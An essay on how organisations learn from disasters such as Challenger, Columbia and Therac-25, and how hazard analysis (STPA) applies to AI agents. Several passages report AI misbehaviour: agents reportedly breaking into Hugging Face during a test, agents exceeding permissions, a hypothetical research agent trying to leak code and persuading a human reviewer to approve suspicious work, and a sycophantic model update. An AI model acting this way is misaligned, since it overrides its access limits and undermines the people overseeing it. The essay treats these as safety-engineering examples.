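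A course built on the classroom story teaches students to object. They can rehearse what to say to an angry customer, whom to call next, and when to go outside the company. But even a brave engineer won't object to damage she has come to see as normal. To prepare her, a course would need to have students practise other skills, such as deciding before a test which results would stop the project, counting the uneventful cases along with the bad ones, and noticing when the burden of proof has shifted.

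In Carter Racing, a business school exercise by Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin, students decide whether to enter a car in a race on a cold day after its engine gaskets have failed in several earlier races. The figures are disguised data from the Challenger case, and the handout gives temperatures only for the races with failures. Students can get the other temperatures by asking, but many groups don't ask and decide to race. They then find out that they could have made the same mistake as the people who decided to launch Challenger, which is hard to learn from a story whose ending they already know.

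### Columbia as a test

The loss of the shuttle Columbia suggests that studying a disaster is not enough to protect an organisation, since NASA knew Challenger better than anyone. On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up during its return sixteen days later, and another seven astronauts died. Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on both investigations, heard "echoes" of Challenger in the second.

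The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had come to accept foam loss much as it had accepted O-ring damage before Challenger. The shuttle's design requirements prohibited foam loss, but foam had been coming off for years, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, the largest piece so far dented part of a booster. Managers gave this strike a lower status than earlier ones and set a deadline for a fix, but the deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight.

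After Challenger, NASA began sorting problems into "in-family" ones, which it had seen before, and "out-of-family" ones, so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention. Because foam was classed as in-family, the reform led NASA to pay less attention to it.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted pictures of the wing from the Defense Department. Managers cancelled the first request and apologised to the department because the engineers had not gone through the proper channels. They told another team to show a "mandatory need" for pictures but didn't explain how. As with Challenger, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, but this time only the pictures could have proved it. Discouraged, the team left the request out of its presentation. Engineers at NASA's Langley centre, who had shared their worries by email, explained afterwards that people "need to stick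 to their expertise".

NASA had learned some things from Challenger. It had redesigned the boosters, and it stopped launches, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracked metal parts that could obviously destroy a shuttle. Engineers at several centres started analysing the foam strike on Columbia without waiting for orders, and one of their teams was at times larger than the whole group on the Challenger conference call.

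The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had not fixed the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger. The agency had made many of the changes the Rogers Commission asked for, then undone them over the years as budgets shrank. It cut its safety staff because it expected contractors to take over the work. In one case, the same person held at least three safety posts. The Board also thought the sheer number of changes had helped convince people that the shuttle was now safe.

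The shuttle's record was reassuring because it flew 87 missions without a major accident between the two disasters. In *Reflections on safety*, a 2024 essay for the OECD's website on AI policy, a former spacecraft test engineer recalls Feynman's finding that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at about one in 100. If the engineers were right, there was still about a 42% chance of 87 safe flights in a row. The programme ended with two losses in 135 flights, slightly worse than the engineers' estimate.

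Columbia is strong evidence that an organisation can know a case well and still repeat it. It is weaker evidence about teaching, because nobody measured what NASA's managers had learned from Challenger, and the Board mainly attributed the accident to budgets, schedules and the chain of command, which no course controls. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan largely wrote the Board's chapter on the two accidents, so its agreement with her theory of normalization of deviance is not independent support. However, the Board found no series of increasingly worried memos about foam comparable to the memos Thiokol's engineers wrote before Challenger. In that respect, the theory describes Columbia better than Challenger, the accident she developed it to explain.

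The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected the shock of the second accident to wear off, as it had after Challenger. It therefore asked for changes to NASA's organisation, so that safety would depend less on people remembering the accidents. One was to create a technical authority, independent of the shuttle programme, that would decide on any exception to the engineering requirements.

### What ethics courses change

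Teachers use Challenger most often in ethics courses, so research on those courses is the closest available evidence on what the case achieves. *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (Antes, Murphy and colleagues, 2009) pooled 26 evaluations and found a modest overall effect. Courses did better if they used cases, involved participants actively, and let them practise realistic decisions. Separate seminars also did better than ethics lessons inside other courses. A disaster case added to a programming class may therefore teach ethics less effectively than it would in a separate seminar, though its technical lessons may fit there well.

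In *Evidence Review of Business Ethics Interventions*, Gulseren and Turner (2019) reviewed this and later meta-analyses for a Canadian business school. They class the effect that Antes and colleagues found as moderate (0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations on their scale), which is similar to the effect of CRM courses on knowledge. For business students, *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* (2009) found only a minimal impact on perceptions, behaviour or awareness. Effects vary a good deal with the teaching method, averaging about 0.31 for courses built on general discussion and 0.37 for courses on following the rules, both considerably less than for the best approaches.

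Logan Watts and colleagues repeated the meta-analysis for the sciences in *Are ethics training programs improving?* (2017), covering 66 studies, 106 courses and about 10,000 participants. They found sizable benefits and considerable improvement over the previous decade. Some of the measured benefit may come from how the courses were evaluated, since both meta-analyses of science courses found larger effects when the person who taught the course also evaluated it. *Modalities for teaching responsible and ethical conduct of research online*, a 2024 paper, still describes the impact in most studies as "modest at best" and reports that many evaluations omit essential details of their methods.

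Watts and colleagues also compared the cases themselves and found that they worked best when they were at least six paragraphs long, moderately complex and low in emotional content. Challenger is a highly emotional case, because children across America watched in their classrooms as the accident killed a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe. A disguised version such as Carter Racing may therefore teach more. On the other hand, business courses did well when they asked students to forecast the consequences of a badly handled situation and to work through the emotions involved. These comparisons are between different courses, and nobody has randomly assigned students to emotional and unemotional versions of the same accident.

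Ethics courses about a particular field had larger effects than general ones. Machine learning engineers might therefore learn more from studying a bad model release than a shuttle accident.

Most of these studies measured what people say. By Gulseren and Turner's count, about 40% of the studies that Watts and colleagues covered tested courses on moral reasoning and judgement, 30% on awareness and knowledge, and 20% on character, which includes how participants see themselves. The strongest effects were on knowledge and on how ethical participants thought they were. Thinking oneself more ethical is not obviously a benefit. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers’ use of questionable research practices* cites work in which training made researchers overconfident about handling ethical problems.

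A student tested after an ethics course knows to look for an ethical problem. Lund might well have given the right answer in such a test, but late on the evening before the launch, he thought he was dealing with an engineering disagreement and an unhappy customer.

Some evidence suggests that ethics teaching can change conduct. *Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication* describes two randomised trials by Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues, in which students who took a class on the ethics of eating meat then bought less of it. In the first trial, meat fell from 52% to 45% of their purchases. The trials measured actual purchases, but students can change their lunch without needing anyone's permission or risking a contract.

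Results on conduct at work are less encouraging. The same 2019 study that raised the problem of overconfidence tested an exercise meant to deter scientists from dubious research practices. The exercise didn't work and, if anything, seemed to encourage people to rationalise. The researchers suggest that reforming institutions may be better than reforming individuals, which is close to what the Columbia Board concluded about NASA.

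### From launch decisions to release decisions

Deciding whether to release an AI model is rather like deciding whether to launch a shuttle, because a few people must say yes or no with a target date and incomplete evidence. *Reflections on safety* takes three warnings from Challenger for developers of general-purpose models: the schedule came before safety, nobody fully understood the O-rings, and the safety culture was weak. Developers release models that still surprise them, much as NASA kept flying with damage it couldn't explain. The essay argues that a company that scales up before evaluating the risks has already made safety a secondary priority.

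Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used Challenger to make almost the opposite point about pressure in their 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks. The space race had largely faded by 1986, so they take the accident as proof that an organisation can cause a catastrophe without a rival. This is a useful warning to anyone who thinks ending the competition between AI companies would be enough to prevent one. But Challenger is a strange example of an organisation under little pressure, because the Rogers Commission gave a whole chapter of its report to the strain of the launch schedule, and Mulloy's remark about April was a complaint about delay.

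Hendrycks and colleagues also describe an AI accident that happened without any pressure. While tidying their code, researchers at OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of the reward meant to make a model more pleasant. The model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped the training until the next morning. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to investigate such near misses, question their own assumptions, and let staff raise problems without fear of retaliation.

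*Reflections on safety* cites SUBSAFE as a programme that does this well. The US Navy set it up after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, and no SUBSAFE-certified submarine has been lost since. In the previous half-century, the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat. NASA was studying SUBSAFE shortly before it lost Columbia. SUBSAFE staff hear the story of Thresher again in their annual training, and they also work under a rule that a submarine must be certified before it dives. The story and the rule support each other, and the safety record doesn't show how much each contributes.

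Giving dissenters a hearing is not enough either. Boisjoly spoke on the call and again in the caucus, and he lost both times. He had no way to get his objection to the people above Reinartz, who might have listened. The anonymous internal channel that California now requires would help an engineer in his position somewhat. OpenAI's rule on written dissent goes further, at least as written, because objections go to people who can stop the run.

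NASA also wanted numbers from Boisjoly when what he had was an observation. OpenAI's expert testers were in a similar position, though with far lower stakes, when they had doubts about the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025. A company could decide in advance to delay a release if expert testers are uneasy about the model, even if they can't explain why and nobody has proved it dangerous.

The comparison with a launch is limited because OpenAI could withdraw that update, while nobody can call back a rocket after ignition. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is closer to a launch because the developer can't get them back. Some models can also do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. For such models, starting the test may be the decision that corresponds to a launch.

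Normalization of deviance also requires a norm. The joint's specification allowed no damage, so the first damaged ring violated it. Few AI models come with such a definite specification, so a team has to set its own limit. For example, it might decide not to release an agent that tries to exceed its permissions in more than one test run in 1,000. The next model does so in three. The team examines the three attempts, finds them harmless, and raises the limit to five. A year later, a model that does so in four runs passes without discussion, although its rate is four times the original limit. The team had a reason for each decision, as NASA did for each flight, but a reviewer who sees only the latest limit won't notice that it has changed. The team should therefore record the original limit next to the current one, along with the reason for each increase.

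Unlike Thiokol, which approved the Challenger launch, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to press reports, it did so because of the model's behaviour in tests, so the decision is not evidence that studying old disasters works. The decision also came two months after the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI would have been unusually careful anyway if the Columbia Board was right about how organisations behave after accidents.

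## Therac-25 and hazard analysis for software

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the computer-controlled Therac-25 gave six patients massive radiation overdoses in the United States and Canada. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), kept telling hospitals that an overdose was impossible, whereas Thiokol's engineers had understood the danger to Challenger. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book on software safety, that no official body investigated the accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), the standard account, reconstructs them from lawsuits and regulators' files.

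### Eight seconds at the keyboard

The Therac-25 gave two kinds of treatment. For shallow tumours it sent a weak electron beam into the patient, with magnets to spread it out. For deeper ones it fired a beam about a hundred times as strong into a metal target, which turned the electrons into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The main hazard was the strong beam coming on while the turntable was in the wrong position.

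The previous model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that blocked the beam if the set-up was wrong. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing code from older machines.

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, a common slip. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return to move through the other entries and turned on the beam. The machine paused and the screen showed "Malfunction 54", which a sheet on the machine explained only as a "dose input 2" error. According to the display, the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units she had requested, so she pressed P to proceed.

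The patient was alone in a shielded room and was getting up to look for help when the second burst hit him. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken. Later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months later.

The software had a race condition, a fault that appears only when two parts of a program running at the same time finish in a particular order. After an operator entered a prescription, the program took about eight seconds to set a group of magnets. It should have checked for changes to the prescription throughout, but it stopped after the first magnet. If the operator changed the prescription from X-rays to electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen within those eight seconds, one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays,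 and the screen showed the corrected prescription. A beginner would probably have typed too slowly to trigger the fault.

The display was wrong because the beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured the dose. An AECL technician later testified that "dose input 2" meant a dose that was either too high or too low.

### The maker's replies

Operators were used to such messages. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days, nearly all of them harmless. After a pause, an operator could resume treatment up to five times by pressing a single key.

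AECL had several chances to find the problem before the accidents in Tyler, Texas. In June 1985 a patient in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the Therac-25 could fire an electron beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers called back three days later to say it could not. In July a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose. AECL couldn't reproduce the fault but suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position. It improved the switch and told hospitals the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer, although it also told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause.

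In December, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. Hospital staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL replied that the Therac-25 could not have caused the burn and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The staff recorded the cause as unknown, partly because they believed the figure for the improved switch.

After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, found nothing and suggested an electrical fault. The hospital started using it again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks. The hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce it until he told them to type fast.

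### Why finding the bug was not enough

AECL first wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap from the cursor key and tape over the switch so that nobody could use the key to edit a prescription. The FDA objected that AECL had not described the defect in the letter or explained why it was dangerous.

In January 1987, a different bug caused Yakima's second overdose. The program checked the turntable only when a counter was not zero. The counter went up by one on each pass through a routine but could only reach 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator gave the set-up command at that moment, and the beam came on while the turntable was in a position meant only for lining up the patient. The patient should have received 86 rads and may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He already had terminal cancer, and he died in April from complications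 of the overdose.

Even a perfect fix for the Tyler bug would not have prevented this accident. Leveson and Turner conclude that there is always another bug, so a machine's safety should not depend on its software being free of them.

The best evidence for this comes from the older Therac-20, which contained the same bug that killed two people in Tyler. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that his machine blew fuses as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it, then worked normally for months. The students were triggering the bug by editing the screen in unusual ways, but the protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance.

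In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent sensor for the turntable, and Canada's regulator asked for one that November. AECL agreed to fit it only after the sixth overdose. The final repairs also included hardware interlocks, a circuit that cut the beam after a single excessive pulse, and understandable error messages. An FDA official wrote that nobody could be certain all the bugs were gone, but that he was confident the new protections would prevent a catastrophe.

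Coding errors also contributed to the accidents, and AECL had hardly any software documentation and did little testing of the software in isolation. Leveson and Turner explain that most other software accidents came from requirements that left out some situation the software would meet, so a class that spends its hour on the Therac-25 race condition is studying the less common kind of failure.

### What Leveson thinks engineers did not learn

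In *The Therac-25* (2017), Leveson reviewed the causes of the accidents to see how much had changed in thirty years, and her findings are mostly discouraging. Engineers still replace hardware protection with software, or let software control the backup. They still assume that code that worked in one product will be safe in another, and that software is safe if it meets its specification. Some new interfaces let an operator turn off an alarm without showing the next operator that it is off. Investigators still blame operators without looking for other causes.

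The Therac-25 kept few records of what it did. Modern systems record a great deal, but Leveson finds that the volume makes it hard to spot a problem before a serious accident. Companies that log everything an AI agent does could easily have the same problem.

Leveson is harshest about numerical risk estimates. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion. Leveson writes that in every software accident she has investigated or read about, someone had used such an estimate to persuade decision makers that the accident couldn't happen. She mostly sees the estimates that failed, so her experience can't show how often they are right, but a tiny probability is poor reassurance if the analysts left out the software. The Navy's SUBSAFE programme bases safety decisions on facts that someone can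 verify by observation, measurement or testing, and doesn't accept predictions of this kind as evidence.

Radiation overdoses also continued, and The New York Times described a series of them in 2010. At one New York hospital in 2005, a computer crashed while a worker was saving a treatment plan, losing the instructions for shaping the beam. The patient then had three treatments with the beam wide open before anyone noticed. Leveson writes that in some of the later accidents, operators were blamed even though they couldn't see or respond to the error messages.

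According to SEBoK's *Medical Radiation*, a case study in an online guide to systems engineering, the United States had about 1,000 medical radiation machines in 1985 and 4,450 in 2009. With that many more machines in use, the number of accidents alone would not show that the machines had become more dangerous. Leveson's argument is stronger on the causes of the accidents, which are much the same as before.

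### In class and after an outage

Computing students usually learn about the Therac-25 through assigned reading. The US Air Force Academy lesson *Case Study* assigns an excerpt from Leveson's book with a handout to complete, and lists the 1993 article as further reading. In *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist blames two deaths on software bugs, a poor interface, an obscure error message and the machine's failure to shut down permanently. Only the bugs are a coding problem, so a teacher could ask students what they would change about the other three.

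A reading list doesn't show whether graduates later insist on an interlock that their manager wants to drop. Leveson's complaints suggest that many engineers don't, but she offers no survey, and some of those engineers may never have studied the case.

After a serious failure, software teams often hold a postmortem, a review that ends in a written report with lessons. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a case study at a national space research centre, points out that every school of software engineering recommends learning from failures, but many organisations have no process for it. Earlier research mostly covers how to run postmortems and what engineers think of them, with much less on how engineers learn from failures in practice or what stops them.

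*Learning From Lessons Learned* (2024) opens with a team lunch at a large technology company in 2018. A recent failure had affected millions of users, and the report on it listed "configuration is code" as a key lesson. This presumably meant that a change to the settings can break a system as badly as a change to the program, and needs the same care. The engineers debated how to interpret the lesson and what it meant for their organisation, even though they knew the system and the failure was recent. Students who read about a radiation machine from the 1980s will need much more help to apply its lessons to their own work.

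People can also draw the wrong lesson from a postmortem. AECL's investigation of the Hamilton overdose led to a better switch and more confidence in the machine.

### STPA, with an AI agent as the example

Hazard analysis is meant to find such problems before anyone gets hurt. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is based on Leveson's view of accidents as failures of control, so it covers unsafe commands and missing feedback as well as broken parts. Mylius (2025) sets out its four steps in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*.

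Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent change its production systems, the computers that serve its customers. The first step is to name the losses the shop wants to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is that customers' orders disappear, which could happen if someone can delete the only copy of the data or if a faulty change stays in place while customers are ordering.

The second step is to draw the control structure, showing who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The shop has two control loops, one inside the other:

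| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on duty | The agent | Assign a task, approve a plan, pause the agent | The agent's written summary |
| AI agent | Production systems | Install code, change settings, delete data, undo a change | Names of databases, output of its commands |

In the third step, the team asks when each command would be unsafe. A command can be unsafe in four ways: it is not given when it is needed; it is given when it does harm; it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it lasts too long or stops too soon. In the fourth step, the team works out why each of these might happen.

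In the first unsafe control action, the agent deletes a database that customers are still using. The agent has to free up storage and finds a database called "orders-old". The returns department looks up every refund there, but the agent assumes from the name that nobody needs the data. It can't see the database's traffic, so the missing feedback is a record of who has used the database recently. The agent also needs to know whether anyone has successfully restored the latest backup.

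The second is that the engineer does not pause the agent while a faulty change is losing orders. The command to install the new checkout code finishes without an error, so the agent correctly reports that the installation succeeded, and the engineer has no reason to step in. She lacks a count of completed orders from the shop's own records, shown next to the time of each change the agent makes.

No part of the shop's system has broken in either case. When the operator in Tyler read that her patient had received 6 of 202 units, she was in much the same position as the engineer.

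The team can now write requirements. For example, the system could block the deletion of any database that someone has used in the past 30 days, and an alarm could sound if completed orders fall sharply after a change. These rules could still fail, since the 30-day rule would not protect a database that the accountants open once a year. STPA provides a systematic set of questions, but the team needs people who know the shop to answer them.

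### The person behind the wheel in Tempe

The engineer in this example is a safeguard only if she has the information and the time to act. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to sit behind the wheel and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

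The NTSB also described a badly designed system. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it waited one second before braking, because Uber had added a delay to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Some months earlier, Uber had also cut the number of employees in each car from two to one.

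In STPA terms, the unsafe control action is that the operator does not brake when someone is in the road. The phone is part of the reason, but Vasquez also got no signal during the seconds when the software could not reliably classify what was ahead. Uber could have checked on its operators using video recordings but rarely did. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision among the contributing factors, and said the company had done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works.

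Vasquez was partly to blame, since the NTSB thought an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash. But Uber's design depended on one person staying alert for hours with almost nothing to do, which people are bad at. A company gives an engineer a similar job when it has her approve several hundred agent actions a day, nearly all of them harmless.

### First reactions from machine learning practitioners

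In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked 30 people at six companies what they thought of STPA and an older method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA). The participants worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, such as unfair treatment of some groups. In FMEA, a team lists the ways each part could fail, scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, and multiplies the three scores.

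They agreed that both methods would bring useful structure to work that was often improvised. They liked that STPA begins with the people who could be harmed and includes the people around the model. But they had trouble deciding where a system ends, and they wondered how either method would work for a large language model with many uses or no fixed use. One researcher said it was already very hard to get anyone to write down a model of an entire machine learning system, which is STPA's second step.

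The practitioners' biggest doubts were about their employers. Product teams get credit for launches, and a product manager described the two methods as "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Participants wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they would invest in it. Rismani and colleagues cite an earlier study of eight practitioners, in which Martelaro and colleagues concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

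The interviews measured first impressions, which are evidence only at the lowest level of Kirkpatrick's scale, reaction. Each participant heard about each method for around five minutes, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and discussed it for ten. There wasn't enough time for proper feedback on STPA's last step, where an analyst works out why an unsafe action would happen. Only two of the 30 participants were engineers, so the people who would have to change the design were barely represented.

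Rismani and colleagues also point out that neither method can determine whether anyone should build the system in the first place. Their example is software that classifies people by gender. An analysis might make it slightly safer, but would not address the objection that this judgement should not be automated.

### STPA and frontier models

By Mylius's account, Rismani and two colleagues showed in 2024 how unsafe actions they had identified with STPA could lead to losses in narrow-purpose AI systems. Mylius then applied STPA to a frontier model. AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts, but he found no systematic method in them for identifying hazards.

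His example is a hypothetical AI company that uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for research and wants to prevent it from leaking confidential code. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this situation, so he could compare his analysis with theirs. He listed the people, models and programs involved, went through their commands and examined four unsafe actions in detail.

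In one of them, the safeguards team detects an attempted leak but is slow to shut the agent down, because the research is urgent and the team lacks the authority to insist. In another, the system orders the agent's memory to be cleared, but a bug prevents this and nobody can check. Operators at Three Mile Island had the same problem with an indicator light. In a third, the agent persuades a human reviewer to approve suspicious work. Mylius attributes this both to the reviewer being persuadable and to a design that lets the agent's arguments reach the reviewer. Analysts who only considered which component might break could easily miss the first and third.

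STPA identified causes that the earlier sketch had not made explicit, but the sketch was not meant to be complete. Mylius also accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. A fairer test would have one team use STPA and another work for the same number of hours without it, then have outsiders judge both lists of causes.

The analysis also covers only the period after the company deploys the agent, not the earlier testing. That was a reasonable limit for a demonstration, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Analysts who study only deployment will miss hazards in the test environment, however carefully they follow the four steps. Mylius recommends that companies try STPA on a real system, with information from its developers.

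The best evidence that this would be worth the effort comes from ordinary software. Google tried STPA on the reliability of one of its services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Google judged that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That would justify the time spent, but Google may be overestimating the benefit, because the defect behind an incident is much easier to recognise afterwards. AI companies would also have to train someone, which Mylius thinks would take a few weeks for a person who already works in system safety.

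Mylius hopes that language models can take over some of the work, since STPA divides it into small steps that a person can check. A tool that does this also needs a hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard analysis tool built around a language model and applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards include a call to the model that leaves no record, a report emailed while errors are unresolved, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. The paper turns the results into 29 principles, each tied to a specific check in the software.

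Most of these hazards come from the software around the model, so a better model would not remove them. However, the developers were examining their own tool, just as AECL examined its own Therac-25 in 1983. An outside team could plant known hazards in a system description and count how many the tool misses.

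## Experiments on learning from stories of failure

Unlike evaluations of CRM and ethics courses that use accident stories, experiments can isolate a story's effect, because researchers can give the story to some people and withhold it from others. Psychologists have done this with students, negotiators and firefighters, and security researchers have tried it with university staff. People in these experiments often remembered a story well but didn't use it.

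### The general and the tumour

The best-known experiments use a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, while weak rays would affect neither the tumour nor the tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

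In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a story with the same structure as the tumour problem. A general wants to capture a fortress where many roads meet. The dictator inside has mined the roads so that a small group can pass but an army can't. The general splits his army into small groups and sends them down different roads so that they arrive at the same time. In one experiment, 76% of students who had this story in front of them and were advised to use it found the solution to the tumour problem, compared with 8% of students without a story.

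In a later experiment, 27 students memorised the story along with two irrelevant ones as a recall exercise, took a break of a few minutes, and then got the tumour problem. The researchers told 12 of them that one of the stories might help, and 11 solved it. Of the 15 who got no hint, three solved it. Two of those three gave incomplete answers and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so perhaps one student in fifteen made the connection unaided. The two groups remembered the story about equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 points.

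The next experiment left out the irrelevant stories, which may have helped a little. Of its 37 students, 43% solved the tumour problem before any hint and 76% had solved it after one. Twenty of them had already spent ten minutes on the problem when they read the story, but this made them no more likely to see its relevance. An engineer stuck on a problem may likewise read about an accident that contains the answer and not notice.

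These samples were small, and Gick and Holyoak warned against generalising from one problem and a few stories. But the effect of the hint was very large, and Bauernschmidt later reproduced it in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. Other students showed no transfer when six minutes and a change of setting separated the stories from the problem. People usually need the lessons of a disaster course months or years after it ends, and always in a different setting.

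Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) point out that people make such connections much less often when the two problems come from different fields and look different. The operators at Three Mile Island would have found it easy to connect the Davis-Besse event to their own situation, but a software engineer who has studied either event has to recognize a similar problem in an agent's log after reading about a reactor valve.

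People can also transfer the wrong idea from an earlier problem. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 45 students first suggested their own plans for capturing the fortress, and 24 of them proposed sending small groups down a single road, one after another. Ten of those 24 later suggested spreading the radiation over time, compared with three of the other 21. This can't work in the puzzle, because the healthy tissue gets the same dose as the tumour.

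### Comparing two cases

A hint helps a lot, but at work there is usually nobody to give one. The alternative is to teach the story so that people remember its general principle as well as its details. In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) had students summarise a single story, or added a statement of the principle or a diagram, but none of this helped much. Students who read two stories and described what they had in common often worked out the principle, and the better they described it, the more likely they were to solve the tumour problem. The statements and diagrams also helped when students read two stories.

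Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Dedre Gentner tested this idea in business schools. One strategy they taught was the contingent contract, in which two parties who disagree about the future make the terms depend on what happens. For example, if the buyer and seller of a company disagree about next year's profits, they could split the difference, but both may be happier with a price that rises if profits turn out as high as the seller expects.

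In these experiments, all participants read the same two short cases. Half compare the cases and write down what they have in common, while the other half write down what is important about each. All of them then negotiate face to face in a situation unlike either case. *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, 1999) found that business students who had compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy from the cases. In a second experiment, undergraduates who had compared the cases were more likely to propose the best strategies and less likely to settle for a compromise.

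The result for the students who read the cases separately matters more for existing courses. In *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams*, Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner found that teams who analysed the two cases one at a time did no better than teams with no training. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson report three further experiments in *Learning and transfer*. In the last one, people transferred the strategy more often the more help they got with comparing the cases.

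Most of the disaster courses described so far teach one accident at a time, which resembles the condition that didn't work. This would be easy to change. A teacher could hand out accounts of the indicator light at Three Mile Island and the dose display on the Therac-25 together, and ask students to write down what the two have in common, which is that neither showed the operator what the machine was really doing. A student who has put this in her own words is more likely to notice it in a third system.

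The negotiation studies are encouraging, but they asked less of students than a disaster course would. Students were trained and tested on negotiation, so they didn't have to apply a lesson to another profession, and the test came soon after the training. The content seems to matter as well. Rattley's *Promoting the transfer of domain principle knowledge through brief example training* found that several kinds of short training with examples worked for negotiation strategies, but found only limited support for using them to make people aware of ethical issues. Comparing Challenger with another case may therefore improve an ethics course less than the negotiation results suggest.

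Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison during learning the best-established way to promote this kind of transfer. Their experiments showed that comparing two new examples can also help people recall similar events already in memory. An engineer who studied past accidents one at a time might still find it easier to recall a relevant one if her team compares two of its own incidents.

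### Errors or successes

Most disaster cases describe people getting something badly wrong. In *Using 'war stories' to train for adaptive performance*, Joung, Hesketh and Neal (2006) tested whether people learn more from such cases than from ones handled well. They wrote case studies based on real events for 59 experienced firefighters who were training to take command at incidents. One group read versions in which the commander made mistakes with severe consequences. The other group read about the same incidents managed without mistakes.

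The results gave "some support" to the hypothesis that people learn more from others' errors than from others' successes. The finding may be weak partly because the study was small. With about 30 people in each group, it would miss a medium-sized effect roughly half the time. The firefighters read about fires, so the study tested only near transfer, which means applying lessons to situations similar to those in the stories.

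In the firefighter study, only the stories with errors ended badly, so any advantage they had could have come from seeing how a decision went wrong or from the shock of the ending. The study also included no stories in which the commander made a mistake and then caught it, the kind that Helmreich and colleagues suspected would teach flight crews the most.

### Knowing how the story ends

Students who study the Challenger disaster know from the start that the shuttle will break apart. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

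In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who weren't told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at about 34%, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57%. Asking people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome did not remove this bias.

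Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge decisions. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues had 112 anaesthesiologists review cases in which a patient had suffered harm. The reviewers saw the same account of the care, but some read that the harm was temporary and others that it was permanent. The share who rated the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent. Since these were experienced specialists judging their own kind of work, students who judge Thiokol's managers or the crew at Portland will probably be at least as unfair, and may conclude that they would never have made such a mistake.

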